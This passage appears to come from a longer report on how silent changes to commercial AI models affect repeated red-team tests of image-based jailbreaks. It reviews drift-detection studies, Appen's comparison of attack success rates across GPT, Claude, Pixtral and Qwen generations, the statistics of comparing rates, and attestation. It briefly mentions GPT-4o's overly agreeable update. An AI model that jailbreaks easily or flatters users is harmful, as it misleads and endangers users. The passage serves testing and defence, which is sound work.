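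All this takes work, and the hand-checking is especially expensive. A small company that wants to know whether its product has a weakness may not need any of it, because one verified success, such as Trail of Bits's theft of calendar data, is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison, and accept that much red teaming is instead meant to find examples of what can go wrong.

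## What becomes of a result when the model changes without notice?

Suppose a researcher reports in February that an image attack works on a commercial assistant, and another tester tries it in June and fails. The February report may have been wrong, the June tester may have done something differently, or the company may have changed the assistant in between. If the company made a silent change, meaning one it didn't announce, outsiders may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

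Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a CVE entry lists the affected versions and users can check which one they have. Users can't reliably tell from a model's name which version they are using. The February report could be correct about the system its author tested and still not be reliable evidence about the system that now has the same name.

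### What can change behind one name

A company can alter many parts of an assistant without renaming it:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. As Ristea and Mavroudis note, the model was called GPT-4o throughout.
- The hidden instructions. In three incidents in 2025, altered instructions reached people using Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.
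- The filters. If a company adds a filter that blocks an image before the model receives it, an attack can stop working although the model is as vulnerable as before.
- The image processing, including the size limits that affect whether small text stays legible.
- The routing, which decides which model or server answers a request. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.
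- The target of an alias.
- The hardware and the software that runs the model, which can slightly alter its calculations.

A dated snapshot solves the alias problem, and its weights stay the same if the developer keeps its promise. But the filters, image processing and servers may still change, and people who use a chat app usually can't choose a snapshot.

Researchers can also make the problem worse by labelling models badly. A paper from January 2026 dates the "releases" of GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to that month, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025. These are probably the test dates, which are useful, but a reader who took them for release dates would look for versions that don't exist.

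The most complete change is retirement. Once a developer shuts a model down, nobody outside the company can repeat tests on it. For example, OpenAI has scheduled o4-mini for shutdown, after which outsiders won't be able to check that model's surgical video results by rerunning the tests. Open models don't have this problem, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

### How often do models change?

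*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave well-known early evidence that two versions of a model can behave very differently. The paper tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell if each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, so it did about as well as guessing at random.

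GPT-4's June version did worse partly because it had stopped working through the problem. Its average answer was about 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, which would matter to anyone comparing jailbreaks.

Random variation can't explain such large differences. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that when Chen's team asked the same version the same questions again, its answers disagreed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

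OpenAI had given the two versions separate names and dates, so these changes weren't silent. But a program using an alias that OpenAI moved from the March version to the June one would have got the new behaviour without its owner changing anything.

According to Kaplan, Kirgis and others (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is closer to what someone repeating an image attack would face. However, tests on two dates can't show when the change happened or what caused it, and Kaplan points out that studies of this kind don't state how small a change they could reliably detect.

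#### Watching 189 endpoints

Testing a model's behaviour every day is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, called log probabilities. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities.

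The numbers vary a little even when nobody has changed the model, partly because servers process many people's requests together. The researchers therefore collect several replies at each of two times and average the log probability of each token. Their measure of change is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i at the two times. To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, they pool all the replies, split them at random many times and recalculate S for each split. If the real S is larger than nearly all the recalculated values, the model has probably changed.

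In controlled tests on open models, this method could detect changes as small as a single step of extra training. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.)

The team then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was high in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The other three included one on Grok 4 and one on GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft Azure.

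None of the providers confirmed a change. When the researchers asked four of them about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The team detected no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which it observed for a combined 6.9 years. By the same rule of thumb as for tests without failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3/6.9, or about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The average across all providers was 0.86, so OpenAI's endpoints seem to have been steadier than most, at least for changes large enough to pass the team's threshold.

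This has little bearing on image attacks on chat apps. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. The providers it monitored did not include Anthropic or Google. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps don't show users log probabilities. Even where the method works, sending the letter "x" doesn't test how a service shrinks pictures, how the model's image encoder reads them or whether a filter blocks a harmful request. A company could change all three without affecting the reply to "x".

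#### Detecting changes from the answers alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to detect model changes that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, and on most prompts it gives the same one every time. On a tied prompt, tiny variations in the calculation can lead to either token. A small change to the model is often enough to break the tie, after which only one of them appears.

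To find tied prompts, the researchers try many short inputs three times each and keep those that give more than one answer. They then sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline and three times at each later check. Three samples from one prompt aren't enough to show that the model has changed, because if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times 25% of the time. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

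The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. A tester who relied on the model's name without reading the changelog would have been testing the wrong model.

Most of these endpoints served inexpensive models, so the results don't show how often flagship models change. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the model's first token. A chat app would be even harder to test, since users normally can't set the temperature to zero.

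A model can also differ between companies that host it. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several providers. In November 2025 their system detected no changes at Moonshot, the model's creator, but detected a change at DeepInfra almost every time it checked. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers in December after a machine failed, which matched a change the system had detected.

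Three of the four researchers work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring system, so they have an interest in showing that it's needed, which makes Parasail's confirmation useful. The confirmation also shows that a detected change may have an innocent cause and no effect on safety.

#### Do dated snapshots stay the same?

Ristea and Mavroudis looked at changes within a single named model. OpenAI's older API labels each answer with a system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the set-up that produced the answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names, always using the same prompt, account and settings.

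The labels changed constantly, even for dated snapshots. The steadiest, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of answers. A snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 labels. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 labels with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot.

A new label shows a difference in the set-up, such as the hardware or serving software, but not necessarily in the model's behaviour. In 2025 Chauvin's team monitored that same August 2024 snapshot through its log probabilities and detected no change. Ristea and Mavroudis later found 129 labels for it. The studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many set-ups can behave almost identically.

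The labels are a poor way to check whether a result still applies, because a tester who treated every new label as a new model would discard almost every result. OpenAI now marks the label as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API, so outsiders will soon have even less information about the set-up.

### Appen's test of two model generations

None of these detection studies used images. The best available comparison of image attacks over time comes from the data company Appen. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. The successors were announced as new models, so the study doesn't measure silent change, but it shows how hard it is to compare two rounds of testing.

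Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 363 pairs of prompts, each making the same request once with an image and once in text alone. The requests concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. In 211 of the image prompts, the harmful part was typed and the picture was harmless. Another 89 put text inside the image, and 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. The image results therefore mostly concern typed requests sent with a picture, rather than hidden or pictured text.

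The team sent each prompt once to every model through its API. People then rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had produced it. They gave 47,408 ratings in the first phase and 34,848 in the second.

Ford and colleagues' overall attack success rates almost always match the share of individual ratings above 1, so they appear to have counted ratings rather than prompts. The last column below, calculated from the published ratings, is stricter and counts only ratings of 3 (moderately harmful) or more.

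| Older and newer model | Success rate with images | Success rate with text | Ratings of 3 or more, images and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 9%, 27% | 30%, 26% | 15.2%, 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5%, 19% | 12%, 20% | 5.7%, 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 61%, 50% | 63%, 60% | 53.4%, 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 47%, 35% | 31%, 33% | 30.9%, 26.9% |

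All four companies have released newer models since. The success rate of attacks using images tripled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, while the rate for attacks using text fell slightly.

#### Which figures are right?

For the first phase, the body of the paper gives attack success rates against GPT-4o of 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text, while the appendix gives 9% and 30%. The difference matters most for text attacks, which were slightly less successful against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o by the appendix's figures, but six times as successful by the figures in the body.

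The appendix is probably right. It also contains estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between prompts and between raters. Like the table, these estimates show GPT-4o as much more vulnerable to text than to images. The researchers also write that GPT-4o was more vulnerable to text, which contradicts the percentages in their main text. Both sets of figures show that attacks with images became more successful.

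#### Did GPT-5 become less safe?

GPT-5 received more ratings above 1 than GPT-4o did, but fewer ratings of 3 or more, so the last column of the table suggests a different conclusion from the headline result. The share of "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. The increase in ratings above 1 came mostly from "mildly harmful" ratings, which Appen's scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. These rose from 4.0% to 13.9%. The published ratings don't separate images from text at each level, so serious harm may have risen with images and fallen with text.

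Claude's increase is better supported. The share of its ratings that were 3 or more rose from 5.7% to 8.2%, which was still the lowest of any model family.

Comparing the two phases is also difficult because 17 people rated the first and 12 rated the second, apparently with no overlap. If the second group was stricter about whether a borderline answer was harmless or mildly harmful, the success rate would rise even if the answers were equally safe. This would affect GPT and Claude most, because so many of their answers were near that border. Stricter rating overall can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pixtral's rates fell.

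The rise for GPT with images remains clear when the team's statistical model accounts for some raters being stricter than others. But the model can only estimate how much the two groups might differ, because no rater worked in both. The team also acknowledges that the model's calculations did not fully converge.

The style of the answers also changed. Default refusals, such as "I can't help with that", made up 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o but only 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 instead gave many harmless answers that engaged with the request. Some of the rise in mild ratings may come from this new style. That could still be a loss of safety if the extra material was harmful, but it isn't the same as GPT-5 becoming easier to jailbreak.

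Appen could resolve much of this without testing any more models by mixing stored answers from both phases and asking one group of people to rate them.

### When does a lower success rate show a change?

Even if every response is judged correctly, chance can make an unchanged model look different. Suppose a tester sends an assistant 200 different image attacks in March, and 30 succeed. In September the tester sends another 200 of the same kind, and 18 succeed. The success rate has fallen from 15% to 9%, which looks like a considerable improvement.

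To check this, first assume that nothing has changed. The best estimate of the success rate is then 48 out of 400, or 12%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two rounds would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0325, or 3.25 percentage points

The observed gap of 6 points is about 1.85 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.065. An unchanged assistant would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so the result is too weak to prove a change.

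The result doesn't prove that the assistant stayed the same, either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 0.3 points to a fall of about 12.3. The tester should report that range instead of writing "no change".

A larger test would help. With 400 attacks in each round and the same success rates, the p-value would be about 0.009. The tester would need roughly 460 attacks per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 15% to 9%.

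Using the same 200 attacks both times can help even more, provided the tester records which ones succeeded. Suppose all 18 attacks that succeeded in September had also succeeded in March, so that 12 stopped working and none started. If the assistant hadn't changed, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 12 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.05%, so this result would be strong evidence of a change. If instead 27 attacks stopped working and 15 others started, the totals would still be 30 and 18, but the evidence would be about as weak as before.

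These calculations assume the attacks are independent, but pictures based on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Kaplan therefore treats all six wordings of a question as one unit when calculating the uncertainty.

Testing more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who runs a separate comparison every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 46% chance of at least one in a year. To avoid this, Leshin and colleagues use a method that adds up the evidence over successive checks.

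Even a convincing p-value doesn't show why the results changed. The developer may have retrained the model, added a filter, or changed how it shrinks pictures.

### Keeping records for a repeat test

A tester who might want to repeat a test should use a dated snapshot of the model where one exists and record the date of every run. The tester should also record the other settings, including the temperature, the level of image detail and any instructions supplied. For a chat app, the tester can record the date, country, account type and model name shown on the screen. Keeping the exact image files also helps, since saving a picture in a different format can alter faint text or small pixel changes.

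The reasoning setting is easy to overlook, and a tester who used different settings on two dates could mistake the effect of the setting for a change in the model, or miss a real change. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

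#### Repeated baselines

Testers should run the first test more than once. If the same attacks succeed 30 times on Monday and 19 times on Tuesday, a result of 18 six months later isn't surprising. Kaplan calls a comparison between two samples of the same model a null test, because the true difference should be zero. On his two open models, most of the random variation came from the models, not the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

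To help locate a change, testers can repeat the copying test with harmless text on each date and also type the forbidden requests. If the assistant copies the text less accurately but refuses typed requests as often as before, a change in image processing is a likely cause.

The tester can also send the attacks to an open model stored on their own computer. That model's weights can't change, so a large shift in the attacks' success rate against it would point to a fault in the tester's software or judging.

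Where an API allows it, a cheap monitor like those of Chauvin's teams could run every day between the two rounds. It might indicate when something changed, and so when to repeat the expensive test, but it wouldn't show whether attacks had become easier.

#### One judge for both rounds

Storing the answers lets one judge score both rounds. This matters when people do the judging, as Appen's study shows, but programs can change too. If the judge is a commercial model behind an alias, its developer may update it between March and September. The attack success rate could then fall because the judge had become stricter about what counts as harmful, even if the assistant's answers had not changed.

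The safest approach is to score all the answers again at the same time, in random order and without dates. Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes largely cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after a change. That's a good reason to use one judge, but its mistakes may differ if the assistant's style has changed, so people should still check a sample from each date by hand.

#### What providers could do

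Developers could remove much of the uncertainty by announcing changes to filters and image processing as well as new models. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger option called attestation. The provider would run the model in secure hardware that signs each answer together with proof of the exact weights and settings that produced it. An auditor could then check, without seeing the weights, that the public was using the system the auditor had tested.

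Attestation would be expensive at the scale of a commercial chatbot and would need the provider's cooperation. Without attestation, outsiders can only compare behaviour. A provider could in principle manipulate that comparison by recognising the test questions and keeping its answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly.

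Most testers can't get attestation, but all of them can store the model's answers. Storage costs very little, and it is the only one of these precautions that still helps after a developer retires the model, because other researchers can rescore the stored answers.
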